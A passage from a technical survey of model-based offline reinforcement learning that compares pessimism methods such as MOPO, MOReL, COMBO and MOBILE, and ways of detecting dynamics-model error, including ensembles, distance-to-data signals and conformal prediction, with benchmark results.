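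Laroche and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the new policy's true return is at least the behaviour policy's minus a small allowance, provided that N∧ is large enough. If N∧ is too large, the agent changes nothing. A second version is also allowed to reduce the probability of a rarely recorded action that looks bad. If C's estimated value were 40, this version would stop using C and give everyone B. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) reports that the second version does better in experiments but only the first has a safety proof.

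The experiments in that later paper used a threshold of N∧ = 10 records because it seemed the best compromise. With ten records, two actions and δ = 0.05, Rashidinejad and colleagues' formula gives a margin of error of 0.47 on an average reward between 0 and 1. Reducing that margin to 0.05 takes about 880 records. A threshold that works well on test problems may therefore be far too low for a useful guarantee.

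In the stay-or-jump example, SPIBB never jumps, because "jump" has no records and the behaviour policy never chose it. The agent gets 10 in both worlds and gives up the chance of 20. The method also needs counts, which are of little use when states are continuous. A robot's model can still be accurate between recorded points, but an agent that uses it there needs another estimate of where its predictions are reliable.

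## Penalising or stopping rollouts where the model is unsure

Instead of counting state-action pairs as SPIBB does, model-based methods for continuous tasks estimate how wrong the dynamics model is likely to be at each pair. MOPO (2020) penalises the policy for visiting pairs where the estimated error is high, while MOReL (2020) ends the rollout there. Most later methods have the same aim but apply the pessimism in a different part of the algorithm.

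### Charging for model error

MOPO trains its policy in the learned model with a reduced reward:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates the model's error at that state-action pair, and λ sets how heavily that error is penalised. The rest of the algorithm follows MBPO, with short rollouts from recorded states and SAC as the learner.

The size of the penalty comes from the telescoping lemma, which limits the model's overstatement at each step to γ · r_max/(1 − γ) times its error D. If u is never smaller than D, then setting λ = γ · r_max/(1 − γ) makes the penalty at least as large as the overstatement at every step. The penalised return is then a safe estimate. For the policy π̂ with the highest penalised return, Yu and colleagues prove that

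J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λ · U(π), for every policy π

where U(π) is the discounted sum of u along π's rollouts in the model. The 2 appears because the model may understate π's return by up to λU(π), and the penalty then takes off the same amount again. If π is the behaviour policy, U(π) should be small, because the model learned from that policy's own paths. The new policy therefore shouldn't do much worse than the recorded behaviour.

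All this depends on u never understating the error, at either recorded or unrecorded pairs. Two different worlds could have produced the stay-or-jump data, which contain no records of jumping. Without an assumption that connects jumping to staying, an estimator that is never too low therefore has to return the largest possible error, D = 2. At γ = 0.9 and with rewards of up to 2, the penalty is 0.9 × 20 × 2 = 36 per jump, so the agent would never jump. Any smaller penalty relies on an assumption about how unrecorded actions resemble recorded ones.

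Even when u is exact, the penalty can be harsh. In the treatment example, D is 0.01 and γ is 0.99, so λ is 99 and a penalty of 0.99 reduces the reward at every step from 1 to 0.01. This makes the penalised return 1, compared with a true return of 33.8. Yu and colleagues give a milder version for problems in which similar states have similar values. If the value changes by at most L per unit of distance, the penalty need only be γL times the distance between the predicted and the real next state. But they concede that nobody can normally verify L.

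The version Yu and colleagues tested has no such guarantee. Its u is the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for the next state and reward. This doesn't measure disagreement between the networks, so if five networks predicted five different next states, each with a small standard deviation, the penalty would be small. Since this u isn't a bound on D, the theoretical λ doesn't apply either. The researchers chose λ by trial and used values from 0.5 to 5 on the D4RL datasets.

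### How large the penalty must be

Suppose the learned model predicts that a jump gives a reward of 1.5 and leads back to the same state. At γ = 0.9, jumping forever then appears to be worth 15, compared with 10 for staying. A penalty of p per jump lowers the value of jumping to (1.5 − p)/0.1, which is below 10 only if p exceeds 0.5. If the penalty is λu, and u is 0.1 for a jump and zero for staying, λ has to exceed 5.

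With a penalty of 0.6 the agent stays, but it still values jumping forever at 9. In world A, where a jump ends the episode with no reward, the true value is 0, and only a penalty of at least 1.5 would stop the estimate from exceeding it. A penalty can therefore lead to the right choice while leaving some value estimates far too high. In world B, where each jump really gives a reward of 2, the agent gets only half of the best possible return with the 0.6 penalty.

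The penalty on staying matters too. If staying has random outcomes, the networks correctly predict a large standard deviation for it, and they may predict a smaller one for jumping, which never appears in their training data. If u is 0.2 for staying and 0.1 for jumping, raising λ makes jumping look better compared with staying.

Replacing the predicted standard deviation with ensemble disagreement avoids that problem, but it fails if the networks share a mistake, which can easily happen when they have the same architecture and training data. If all of them predict a reward of 1.5 and the same next state, their disagreement is zero, so the penalty is zero for any λ. In the earlier cart example, every linear model fitted to small actions misses the motor's limit, so even a hundred of them would make the same wrong predictions.

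A very large multiplier isn't a safe default, because it also discourages useful actions that the model predicts well. Ni and colleagues added a disagreement penalty to their long rollouts, and raising its multiplier from 0.2 to 5 cut the average score on 12 D4RL locomotion datasets from 80.4 to 57.4.

### Stopping at the edge of the known region

MOReL divides state-action pairs into known and unknown. A pair is known if the agent can guarantee that the model's predicted distribution over next states is within a total variation distance of α from the true one. All other pairs are unknown, even if the model happens to be right about them. An unknown pair leads to an extra state, HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step.

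Kidambi and colleagues bound a policy's return in this pessimistic model, J_pess, from both sides. With κ equal to the largest reward R_max,

J_pess(π) ≤ J(π) + b₀ + 2γR_max · α/(1 − γ)²

J_pess(π) ≥ J(π) − b₀ − 2γR_max · α/(1 − γ)² − 2R_max/(1 − γ) · E[γᵀ]

The term b₀ allows for errors in the estimated distribution of starting states, and T is the number of steps before the policy first meets an unknown pair in the real environment. T appears only in the lower bound, because halting can make a policy look worse than it is but not better. Nothing the model would have predicted for unknown pairs can inflate the estimate.

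Errors at known pairs can still make the bound loose. In the treatment example the α term is 99, which is as loose as the earlier bound. With more data α shrinks towards zero, leaving only the last term of the lower bound. This term is smaller the later a policy first meets an unknown pair. A good policy that meets one after 100 steps may lose up to 73 in the pessimistic model, while one that meets it after 500 steps loses at most 1.3. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, the learned policy also does at least as well as the behaviour policy.

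The agent can't compute α in practice, so MOReL trains four networks and flags a state-action pair as unknown when the largest distance between any two of their predictions exceeds a tuned threshold. In the stay-or-jump example, if the jump is flagged, it earns at most one reward of 1.5 before the rollout halts, so the agent stays. If all four networks predict the same 1.5, no positive threshold flags the jump.

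Kidambi and colleagues compared the return in the pessimistic model with the real return throughout training on four simulated robots. The two rose together, and the pessimistic return never substantially exceeded the real one. This is direct evidence that the model's estimates were safe, although all four datasets came from partly trained policies. MOReL did much worse with data from untrained random policies, with returns of 2,698 instead of 6,028 on the halfcheetah and 1,290 instead of 3,709 on the walker.

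Stopping a rollout is stricter than penalising it. In the stitching example, the unrecorded step from B to F earns a reward of 20 and the recorded step to E earns 10. Under MOPO, the agent goes to F as long as the penalty is below 10. Under MOReL, if the networks disagree too much about the step to F, the agent goes to E however large the reward at F. Yu and colleagues argue for the penalty because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states.

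### Pessimism in the values or in the model

Both methods need an estimate of the model's error. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *COMBO*, removed that requirement by extending CQL to simulated data. Their critic trains on a mixture of real and synthetic transitions. A second term in its loss lowers the values of pairs that the policy visits in the model and raises the values of recorded pairs. In a table of values, each update gives

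Q(s, a) = target − β · [ρ(s, a) − d(s, a)] / [f · d(s, a) + (1 − f) · ρ(s, a)]

where ρ is the pair's share of the policy's simulated experience, d is its share of the dataset and f is the proportion of real data in the mixture. (This assumes that the current policy also generates the rollouts.) For an unrecorded pair d is zero, so the penalty is β/(1 − f), however often the policy visits the pair. With f = 0.5 that is 2β, and any β above 0.25 takes more than the necessary 0.5 from each jump.

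This works even if every network predicts 1.5, because the penalty depends on missing records, not on disagreement between networks. But it penalises accurate predictions as much as wrong ones, so COMBO would penalise jumping equally in world B. With a neural network in place of the table, shared weights blur these differences, and a simulated pair close to the data keeps more of its value.

Yu and colleagues prove that for a large enough β, the policy's average estimated value over starting states is no higher than its true value. Unlike CQL's guarantee, this one allows overestimates at individual recorded states, so COMBO is less pessimistic about the recorded data. They also prove a form of safe improvement over the behaviour policy, with an allowance for sampling error and model bias. The required β depends on these unknown errors, so they tried a few settings for each task and kept the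 one that gave simulated pairs the lowest values relative to recorded ones. This method needs no runs in the environment.

RAMBO (2022) builds the pessimism into the model. According to *VIPO* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), RAMBO trains the model adversarially to lower the policy's value while still predicting the recorded transitions accurately. ROMBRL, described earlier, works on a similar principle. In the stay-or-jump example, the model can switch to predicting that a jump ends the episode, because no record contradicts this. A shared initial mistake about jumping then needn't last, since training keeps lowering the predicted value of jumping for as long as the policy jumps.

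### Disagreement about value

MOBILE, from 2023, still penalises disagreement, but measures it over Bellman targets instead of next states. Each network predicts a next state, the critic estimates its value, and the penalty is proportional to the standard deviation of those values. If three networks place the hopper's foot in clearly different positions, each worth 50, the penalty is zero because the difference doesn't affect the return. If three others predict nearly the same posture, but one predicts the start of a fall, the values might be 50, 50 and 20, with a standard deviation of about 14.

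This brings the penalty closer to G, the error that matters in the telescoping lemma. But G uses the policy's true values, and MOBILE has only the critic's estimates. If the critic doesn't assign a lower value to the start of a fall, all three values will be 50 and the penalty disappears. It also disappears when the networks all make the same mistake.

MOBILE's guarantee assumes that this disagreement, times some constant, bounds the error in the Bellman target everywhere. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes this only near the data, and ends rollouts elsewhere. Its model assigns an energy to each combination of state, action and next state, with low energy for plausible combinations. The model learns to give each recorded next state a lower energy than 20 false ones. To make the false states hard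 to tell from real ones, the method compresses a real next state to five or ten numbers, perturbs them and expands the result again. This should produce a sharp boundary around the states that can occur.

The method predicts by starting from a guess and taking small, slightly random steps towards lower energy. It stops the rollout if the final energy is above a threshold, and otherwise applies a MOBILE-style penalty for disagreement among five such models. An energy model can also represent sudden changes, such as a foot striking the ground, where an ordinary network tends to average two possible outcomes and predict one that never occurs.

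Their bound on the loss combines the two safeguards:

J(π\*) − J(π̂) ≤ 2β · Σ γᵗ E[u at known pairs] + 2R_max/(1 − γ) · P(π\* ever meets an unknown pair)

where π\* is an optimal policy, u is the disagreement over targets and β is the constant in the assumption. The second term is cruder than MOReL's, because it doesn't discount late encounters. If the optimal policy is certain to meet an unknown pair at some point, even after 500 steps, then at γ = 0.99 the term is 200 R_max. No two policies can differ by more than that, so the bound is empty in such cases.

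On three medium datasets, the full method averaged 92.2. It averaged 85.5 without stopping and 63.4 without the penalty, so most of the benefit came from the penalty. The method gives a stopped rollout a future value of zero, whereas MOReL imposes a lasting negative reward. A value of zero deters the policy only if continuing would have been worth more than zero. If every step earns a negative reward, for example for fuel use, a policy could score best in the model by heading straight for states where the model is unsure, because that ends the rollout.

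### Current scores on D4RL

The scores in the original papers are out of date. In 2020, MOPO averaged about 37 on the 12 locomotion datasets in the first version of D4RL. Retrained on the second version, it averages 70.3. Recent tables still list 66.8 for COMBO and 64.4 for MOReL, taken from those methods' own papers, so their ranking below the retrained MOPO is weak evidence that they perform worse.

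In a 2026 comparison of 16 methods by Ni and colleagues, VIPO has the highest average, 83.6, and MOBILE averages 80.0. Fang and colleagues report 80.8 for their energy model but don't compare it with VIPO. Ni and colleagues tuned their own method by its score in the real simulator, as is usual on this benchmark.

VIPO changes how the model learns and leaves the pessimism to an existing method, which is MOBILE for the 83.6. It estimates the behaviour policy's value in two ways, once from the recorded transitions (V_data) and once from the model's predictions for the same states and actions (V_model). The model then minimises

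−log-likelihood of the recorded outcomes + λ · E[(V_data − V_model)²]

This addresses the mismatch between likelihood and return. In the treatment example, understating the risk of decline barely lowered the model's likelihood, but if the records reflect the true risk, the second term penalises that error heavily.

On held-out transitions, the added term reduced the average prediction error from 0.173 to 0.121, although more than half of the reduction came from halfcheetah-medium. Adding the same term raised MOPO's score from 70.3 to 74.4. The gain was larger on NeoRL, a benchmark with narrower data, where VIPO with MOBILE averaged 73.3 and MOBILE alone averaged 60.7. MOPO averaged 28.5 there, about half the score of CQL, which uses no model. MOBILE also scored zero on all six AntMaze tasks that Chen and colleagues tested, so a high average on locomotion tasks doesn't mean a method will do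 well on long tasks with rare rewards.

VIPO's extra term gives no information about actions that the behaviour policy never took. In the stay-or-jump example, both estimates of the behaviour policy's value are 10 whatever the model predicts for a jump, so a prediction of 1.5 adds nothing to the loss. VIPO's lead probably comes from a more accurate model near the data.

### Two tasks that reward new behaviour

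The locomotion tasks reward the same running that the behaviour policies were trained to do. Yu and colleagues tested whether synthetic transitions can help an agent learn a new behaviour. They trained SAC agents for a million steps to make a halfcheetah and a four-legged ant run forwards, kept every transition, and recalculated the rewards for a different task. The new reward favours height as well as speed in halfcheetah-jump, and running at 30 degrees to the original direction in ant-angle. The COMBO paper added a third task, in which a robot arm must learn to close a door from data on opening it.

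| Task | Average recorded episode | Best recorded episode | CQL (no model) | MOPO | MOReL | COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-jump | −1,023 | 1,809 | 741 | 4,017 | 3,229 | 5,309 |
| ant-angle | 867 | 2,312 | 2,473 | 2,531 | 2,660 | 2,777 |
| door closing (success) | 5% | 100% | 37% | 66% | 43% | 98% |

The halfcheetah result is the best evidence in this group of papers that a learned model can take an agent beyond its data. MOPO scored more than twice as high as the best recorded episode, while CQL fell well short of it. The penalty was essential to MOPO's result. Without it, MOPO averaged −981, with a standard deviation of 5,625 between runs.

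The ant result is much weaker. An ant that runs straight ahead earns 87 per cent (the cosine of 30 degrees) of what it would earn at the same speed in the rewarded direction. Turning a straight run by 30 degrees therefore raises its reward by about 15 per cent, and MOPO beat the best recorded episode by 9 per cent. CQL also beat that episode without synthetic data, so an agent can do this without a model, by stitching together good parts of several episodes. The door task has a similar weakness, since some recorded episodes already ended with the door closed.

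Halfcheetah-jump doesn't go very far from its data either. The dataset is the agent's whole training history, from its first random movements to skilled running, so it contains a wide range of postures and actions. MOPO's rollouts on this task lasted five steps, so every simulated state lay within five steps of a recorded one. The height involved is also modest. The new reward gives apparently up to 3 per step for speed, subtracts a small penalty for large actions and adds 15 times the height gained. MOPO's return is about 4 per step over 1,000 steps. If the halfcheetah ran at the full rewarded speed, its body would need to average only about 7 centimetres above its starting height to earn the remaining 1 per step, plus a few more centimetres to offset the penalty. COMBO's return would require about 15 centimetres.

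In both of their tasks, Yu and colleagues generated the rollouts with random actions because these worked better than the policy's own. They suggest that random actions explore unfamiliar states more widely. This meant the model had to predict the results of many arbitrary short movements, which the critic combined into a jump or a turn.

When they turned the rewarded direction further from the recorded one, MOPO's advantage disappeared:

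| Rewarded direction | Average recorded episode | Best recorded episode | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 degrees | 1,106 | 3,169 | 2,571 |
| 60 degrees | 847 | 1,954 | 841 |
| 90 degrees | −902 | 839 | −503 |

At 45 degrees, MOPO still did far better than the average episode but no longer beat the best one. At 60 degrees it did no better than the average, and at 90 degrees it lost reward overall. MOPO also fell short of the best recorded episode in a simulated HIV treatment task, scoring 13,485 against 15,986, while an agent that could experiment online reached 25,716.

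The COMBO paper attributes MOPO's lower scores on halfcheetah-jump and ant-angle largely to its error estimate, which tracked the model's true error poorly on both tasks. In the MOPO paper, however, Yu and colleagues replaced the estimate with the model's true prediction error, and the score on halfcheetah-jump was 3,819, slightly below the 4,017 MOPO scored with its own estimate. A penalty based on ensemble disagreement scored 3,577 on halfcheetah-jump and 2,256 on ant-angle, the latter below the best recorded episode.

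## How well model error can be detected

Any safeguard that penalises or stops a rollout needs a signal that is high where the dynamics model is wrong. Measuring the error itself requires taking the action in the environment, which is impossible offline, so methods use proxies. On benchmarks, researchers can test a proxy by replaying model-generated states and actions in the true simulator and comparing the outcomes with the model's predictions.

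### Randomness and ignorance

A prediction can be wrong because the outcome is random (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model lacks data (epistemic uncertainty). Only epistemic uncertainty shrinks with more data, and only it is a reason to distrust a synthetic transition. If a model correctly predicts that a treatment works half the time, its estimate of the treatment's average value is also right, even though each outcome is random.

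An ensemble provides an estimate of each. If network *i* predicts a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ², the variance of the ensemble as a whole is

average of the σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ

The first term is the predicted randomness and the second is the disagreement. Suppose three networks predict that a drug lowers blood pressure by 8, 10 and 12 points, each with a standard deviation of 3. The predicted randomness is then 9 and the disagreement is about 2.7, so most of the uncertainty comes from differences between patients.

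Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are hard to separate in practice. Benechehab, Thomas and Kégl (2024), in *Deep Autoregressive Density Nets vs Neural Ensembles for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the D4RL locomotion simulators are deterministic, so all model error there is epistemic. A network trained on data from these simulators still predicts a variance, which mostly reflects how badly the network fits the data. That may be why MOPO's penalty, which uses predicted variance, works on these tasks.

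Other signals compare a synthetic transition with the records directly. Each signal has its own way of missing an error:

| Signal | High when | Can be low despite an error when |
|---|---|---|
| predicted variance | outcomes vary, or the network fits poorly | the input is unlike the training data |
| ensemble disagreement | the networks predict different outcomes | the networks share a mistake |
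| distance to the nearest record | no recorded transition is close | the dynamics change sharply between neighbours |
| density or reconstruction score | a network trained on the records reconstructs the input badly | that network also reconstructs unfamiliar inputs well |
| trajectory support | the last few steps resemble no recorded sequence | a familiar-looking sequence has a wrong outcome |

### Signals from an ensemble

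In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Lu, Ball and colleagues compared six ensemble signals with the true one-step error on halfcheetah and hopper. In one test, they trained models on one D4RL dataset and measured their errors on datasets from other policies. In the other, they trained policies in the model without a penalty, chose among those whose returns the model overestimated most, and replayed the model-generated steps in the true simulator. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the signal ranks transitions exactly by their error and 0 means no relation.

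| Signal | Halfcheetah, other datasets | Halfcheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other datasets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| largest predicted variance (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| largest gap between two networks (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| variance of the networks' log-likelihoods | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
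| divergence of one network from the rest | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The sixth signal, the ensemble's variance, performed almost identically to its standard deviation. The three best signals in the table have similar scores. On halfcheetah, all three scores fell by about 0.2 on transitions from policies that exploit the model, which a safeguard most needs to catch. There was no similar drop on hopper.

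Lu and colleagues also tested how well the signals detect the largest errors. They used the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen transition with one of these errors gets a higher score than a randomly chosen transition without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The ensemble's standard deviation reached 0.90 for the largest 10% of errors and 0.93 for the largest 1%.

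Even so, most alarms can be false when bad transitions are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 transitions are bad, and a detector flags 8 of them along with a tenth of the good ones. Then 99 of its 107 alarms are false. Average precision, which is roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over all thresholds, reflects this problem. It was 0.55 for detecting the worst tenth of errors but only 0.25 for the worst hundredth.

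The same signals were worse at identifying transitions far from the data, with an AUROC of 0.79 for the farthest tenth. Lu and colleagues found that errors came in spikes rather than rising steadily with distance, and that predictions in a rollout could become accurate again after a spike. This is some of the better evidence that a model can be right outside its data and that disagreement can partly reflect this. Lu and colleagues suggest this may explain why model-based methods succeed.

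### Distance to the data

Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *SUMO*, replaced disagreement with a search through the dataset. Their signal for a synthetic transition is

u = log(1 + distance from (s, a, s′) to the nearest recorded transition)

In a comparison of four signals for detecting model error, a policy was trained in the model without a penalty and used to simulate 100 steps from each of 100 recorded states. The error was measured by comparing each predicted next state with the true one. Over 15 D4RL datasets, SUMO's rank correlation with the error averaged 0.83, against 0.71 for MOReL's signal and 0.70 for MOPO's. SUMO had the highest correlation of the four on 11 datasets.

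Most of this advantage comes from including the predicted next state. On six of the datasets, the average correlation was 0.83 with *s*, *a* and *s′*, but 0.63 with *s* and *a* alone, which is lower than for either ensemble signal. An unfamiliar action is therefore a fairly weak sign of error, weaker than a predicted outcome unlike any in the data.

MOPO's average score rose from 59.7 to 69.3 when it used SUMO as its uncertainty signal, while MOBILE's rose only from 85.6 to 88.2. SUMO's search also becomes computationally demanding as the dataset and the number of state variables grow.

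The distance to the nearest recorded data doesn't depend on whether the models disagree. In the cart example, all the linear models make the same wrong prediction for an action of 10, but the distance is large because the nearest recorded action is 1. However, it would be equally large if the motor had no limit and the prediction were correct.

Distance also has to be measured sensibly, because two positions on opposite sides of a wall can have similar coordinates but be many steps apart. *Uncertainty Estimation Using Riemannian Model Dynamics for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) measures distance along a path through a learned model's internal representation, adding up how much the predicted next state changes on the way. In a grid of four rooms, this distance was close to walking distance, while straight-line distance in the same representation was not.

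The learned distance measure clearly beat ensembles and straight-line distance as a penalty on simulated driving tasks, but its results on D4RL were mixed. Its return was 1,269 on walker2d-medium, compared with 518 for MOPO, but 2,560 on halfcheetah-random, compared with 4,114 for MOPO. The model learns this measure from the same dataset, so a wall that no recorded journey came near may not affect the distance at all.

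### Several filters in a row

If each signal misses different errors, combining them might help. MoReBRAC, which Agand and Chen (2026) introduced in *Beyond Static Datasets*, puts every synthetic transition through three tests before adding it to ReBRAC's training data:

- A variational autoencoder, a network that compresses recorded state-action pairs and reconstructs them, must give the new pair a good score.
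- Small disturbances to the state and action must not change the prediction much.
- Three predictions, each made with different random parts of the network switched off, must agree. This is a cheap substitute for an ensemble.

MoReBRAC averaged 76.9 over 12 D4RL datasets. It averaged 29.6 without the autoencoder, 72.6 without the random switching, and 75.3 without the disturbance test. The autoencoder's score is also used to set a reward penalty and to determine when a rollout ends, so removing the autoencoder may have disabled several safeguards at once.

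These figures suggest that poorly filtered transitions can ruin a policy. They are weaker evidence that filtered transitions help, because ReBRAC without synthetic data averaged 76.3. MoReBRAC did better on random data (23.0 against 18.7) and worse on expert data (102.4 against 106.1). Even the gain on random data is hard to interpret, because Agand and Chen trained the dynamics model and the autoencoder on a mixture of D4RL datasets that included expert trajectories. The filters could therefore accept good running that the random dataset doesn't contain. Agand and Chen also concede that no amount of synthetic data can recover a mechanism missing from the records.

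### Support for a whole sequence

A rollout can drift into an impossible sequence even when each step looks plausible. *In-Distribution Imagination for Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Sreenath, 2026) therefore scores the last eight transitions together. An encoder turns this window into a code of 64 numbers. It is trained on recorded trajectories to give similar codes to nearby windows from the same trajectory and different codes to windows from different trajectories. The support score is the average distance from the new window's code to the ten nearest codes from the recorded data, so a high score means poor support.

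The cut-off is the 95th percentile of the scores that recorded windows get when compared with the other recorded windows. Each rollout starts from a recorded state with at least seven transitions before it, so the first window contains seven real steps and one simulated step. If a new step raises the score above the cut-off, the method discards that step and ends the rollout. Rollouts last at most ten steps, and the method accepted an average of 6.2 steps on halfcheetah, 4.8 on hopper and 3.7 on walker2d.

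On halfcheetah-medium, Kim and Sreenath compared four scores with the accumulated rollout error, the gap between the simulated state and the state that the same actions really lead to:

| Score | Correlation with rollout error | AUROC for high-error rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| ensemble disagreement | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| one-step error | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| nearest neighbours of the window, without In-Distribution Imagination's full score | 0.79 | 0.84 |
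| In-Distribution Imagination | 0.94 | 0.91 |

An AUROC of 0.63 means that disagreement ranks a bad rollout above a good one in only 63 of 100 pairs. This result is not directly comparable to the much better ones of Lu and colleagues, who measured the error of each step from its own starting state. Disagreement estimates that one-step error, so there is no particular reason to expect it to track the drift that accumulates over a rollout. This drift matters less to a critic that learns from single transitions.

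The correlation of 0.94 also needs a simpler baseline for comparison. Kim and Sreenath plot one point for each step, averaged over many rollouts. The average error rose from about 0.03 to 0.14 over ten steps, so the step number alone would probably correlate strongly with it too. They don't report that correlation.

The detection test covers one dataset. The control test covers three, each reduced to 100 episodes, and the differences between detectors are much smaller there. Stopping rollouts by ensemble uncertainty gave scores of 86.4 on halfcheetah, 81.7 on hopper and 77.8 on walker2d. Stopping them by trajectory support gave 88.1, 85.4 and 81.9. With no synthetic data the scores were 67.4, 61.2 and 58.7, so ensemble uncertainty, the weaker detector, already provided most of the benefit. All these agents used a learner that keeps the policy close to recorded actions, so the test is a poor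 guide to what would happen further from those actions.

### Right order, wrong size

A signal can rank model errors correctly and still get their size wrong. Correct ranking is enough for a penalty that only has to discourage the worst transitions, but a guarantee about returns requires accurate error sizes. A predicted spread is calibrated if outcomes fall within it as often as they should, which for a normal distribution means that 68 per cent lie within one standard deviation of the prediction.

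Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested the released model of a four-legged robot. The model has five predictors, and its designers penalise disagreement among them. Over 100 simulated steps, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90, and disagreement ranked errors better than the step count did. But only 4.6 per cent of outcomes fell within one standard deviation of the prediction. This is partly because the software feeds the average prediction back to all five predictors at every step, so their differences can't accumulate. When each predictor continued from its own predictions, the figure rose to 33 per cent.

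The spread of the models' predictions was already too small after one step, and had to be multiplied by 6.6 to contain 68 per cent of outcomes. A larger λ can compensate for that in a MOPO-style penalty. But at 100 steps the necessary factor was 31, so no single multiplier would make the spread a measure of accumulated error.

The predictors' own variances were useless, at less than a thousandth of the size of the error. Singh traced this to the training loss, which compares the recorded outcome *y* with a random sample from the predicted distribution. On average, that loss equals

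(μ − y)² + σ²

which is smallest when σ is zero, however noisy the data are. Anyone who took the low variance as a sign of a predictable robot would be mistaken.

Ensembles can also overestimate their error. Benechehab and colleagues compared an ensemble with a single autoregressive model, which predicts the state variables one at a time, each given the earlier ones. On held-out hopper data, the ensemble's predicted range was too wide, with the true outcomes bunched near the middle. On hopper-medium, the largest gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.233 for the ensemble and 0.056 for the autoregressive model, where 0 is perfect calibration.

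With a MOPO-style penalty, policies trained with the autoregressive model scored 67.0 on that dataset, and those trained with the ensemble scored 14.1. On hopper-random both scored about 32, even though the autoregressive model explained only 50 per cent of the variation after ten steps and the ensemble explained 94 per cent. Benechehab and colleagues conclude that one-step calibration matters more than long-range accuracy for a critic that learns from single steps. The evidence is thin. They used one simulated robot and three runs per setting, and they chose each run's best policy by testing it in the real simulator. They also measured calibration on held-out transitions from the same dataset, which gives little evidence of calibration on actions missing from the data.

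### When every network is wrong together

An ensemble is most useful when its members make independent mistakes, but often they don't. In the robot model that Singh tested, the five predictors shared 89 per cent of their parameters. Training separate networks increased the ratio of spread to error by a factor of 1.8, but the spread was still too small. Separate networks can also make the same mistake, as the linear models of the cart do, and their disagreement then doesn't reflect it.

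*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a paper on networks that replace engineering simulations, notes that ensemble disagreement involves no explicit comparison with the training inputs, and recommends testing whether it rises on unfamiliar ones. In Vakalis's tests of learned world models, reported in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026), disagreement ranked errors near the training data, but the ranking deteriorated farther away. Adding a measure of support didn't fix this. The combined score, fixed before the test, ranked errors on held-out groups of environments worse than disagreement alone in both directions of transfer.

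A detector can show that evidence for a prediction is missing, but without further assumptions, no detector can tell whether the prediction is wrong. In the stay-or-jump example, suppose the model predicts exactly what a jump does in world B. That prediction is badly wrong in world A, yet any signal computed from the data gives it the same score in both worlds. A detector using that signal will therefore either miss the error in world A or raise a false alarm in world B.

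Known physics can be used to check a model's predictions without a record of the true outcome. Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, checked whether predicted joint angles change as the predicted joint speeds imply. This check ranked simulators well by accuracy within some groups, but it did not work for detecting errors while a simulator was running. A prediction can also pass the check and still be wrong about whether the robot falls.

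### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction turns any error signal into an interval with a stated chance of containing the truth, without assuming that errors follow a normal distribution or that the model is any good. In the common split version, one sets aside *n* transitions that the model did not train on and computes the error on each. For an accepted failure rate α, let *q* be the error at position

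⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

in order of size, where the brackets mean rounding up. The interval is the new prediction plus or minus *q*. With 99 held-out transitions and α = 0.1, *q* is the 90th smallest error.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, an assumption that *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) states explicitly. Exchangeability means that every ordering of the new case and the held-out ones is equally likely. If this holds, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90.

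A new policy breaks this assumption by choosing different actions. In the cart example, no recorded action is large enough to reveal the motor's limit, so all 99 held-out errors are zero, and so is *q*. For an action of 10, the method's interval contains only the model's prediction of 20, but the cart moves by 3. Adding more held-out transitions from the same source, or weighting them differently, would make no difference.

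Even under exchangeability, the guarantee is an average over cases. A 90 per cent interval can be wrong every time in a region that supplies 5 per cent of the data, provided it is right often enough elsewhere. Marques and Berenson (2026), in *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images*, adjust the intervals to local conditions and calibrate them for a new environment with data from visually similar ones. This can extend a guarantee to a place nobody has visited, but it wouldn't help if places that look alike had different dynamics, as when only one of two similar-looking roads is icy.

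Rollouts make exchangeability harder to satisfy because successive steps depend on each other. The independent units are closer to whole episodes than to transitions, and Singh's robot data contained only ten episodes in its 10,000 rows. Rescaling the spread separately for each horizon, with nine episodes for calibration and the tenth for testing, brought coverage at one standard deviation close to 68 per cent. At two standard deviations and 100 steps, coverage was 84 per cent, compared with 95 per cent for a normal distribution. For models that Singh trained without the test episodes, the rescaling succeeded in only 72 of 180 checks, although average coverage at 100 steps was close to the target.

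A guarantee for a whole rollout is even harder to get. The simplest way is to divide the accepted failure rate among the steps. For 90 per cent confidence over 100 steps, each step needs 99.9 per cent, which requires at least 999 calibration episodes.

Adaptive conformal prediction handles changing conditions by widening its intervals after they miss the true outcome and narrowing them after they contain it. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) uses this method because predictions over time easily violate exchangeability. But the adjustment requires the true outcome of each prediction, and an offline agent gets no new outcomes until someone deploys its policy.

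## Planning for the average plausible model

Most of the methods described so far train policies that respond only to the current state, so a deployed agent does not adapt to the outcomes it observes. In Bayesian offline learning, the agent keeps many models that fit the data and trains a policy to do well on average across them. The policy has a memory, so after deployment the agent can use the outcomes of its actions to work out which model is closest to the truth.

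### The average and the worst case

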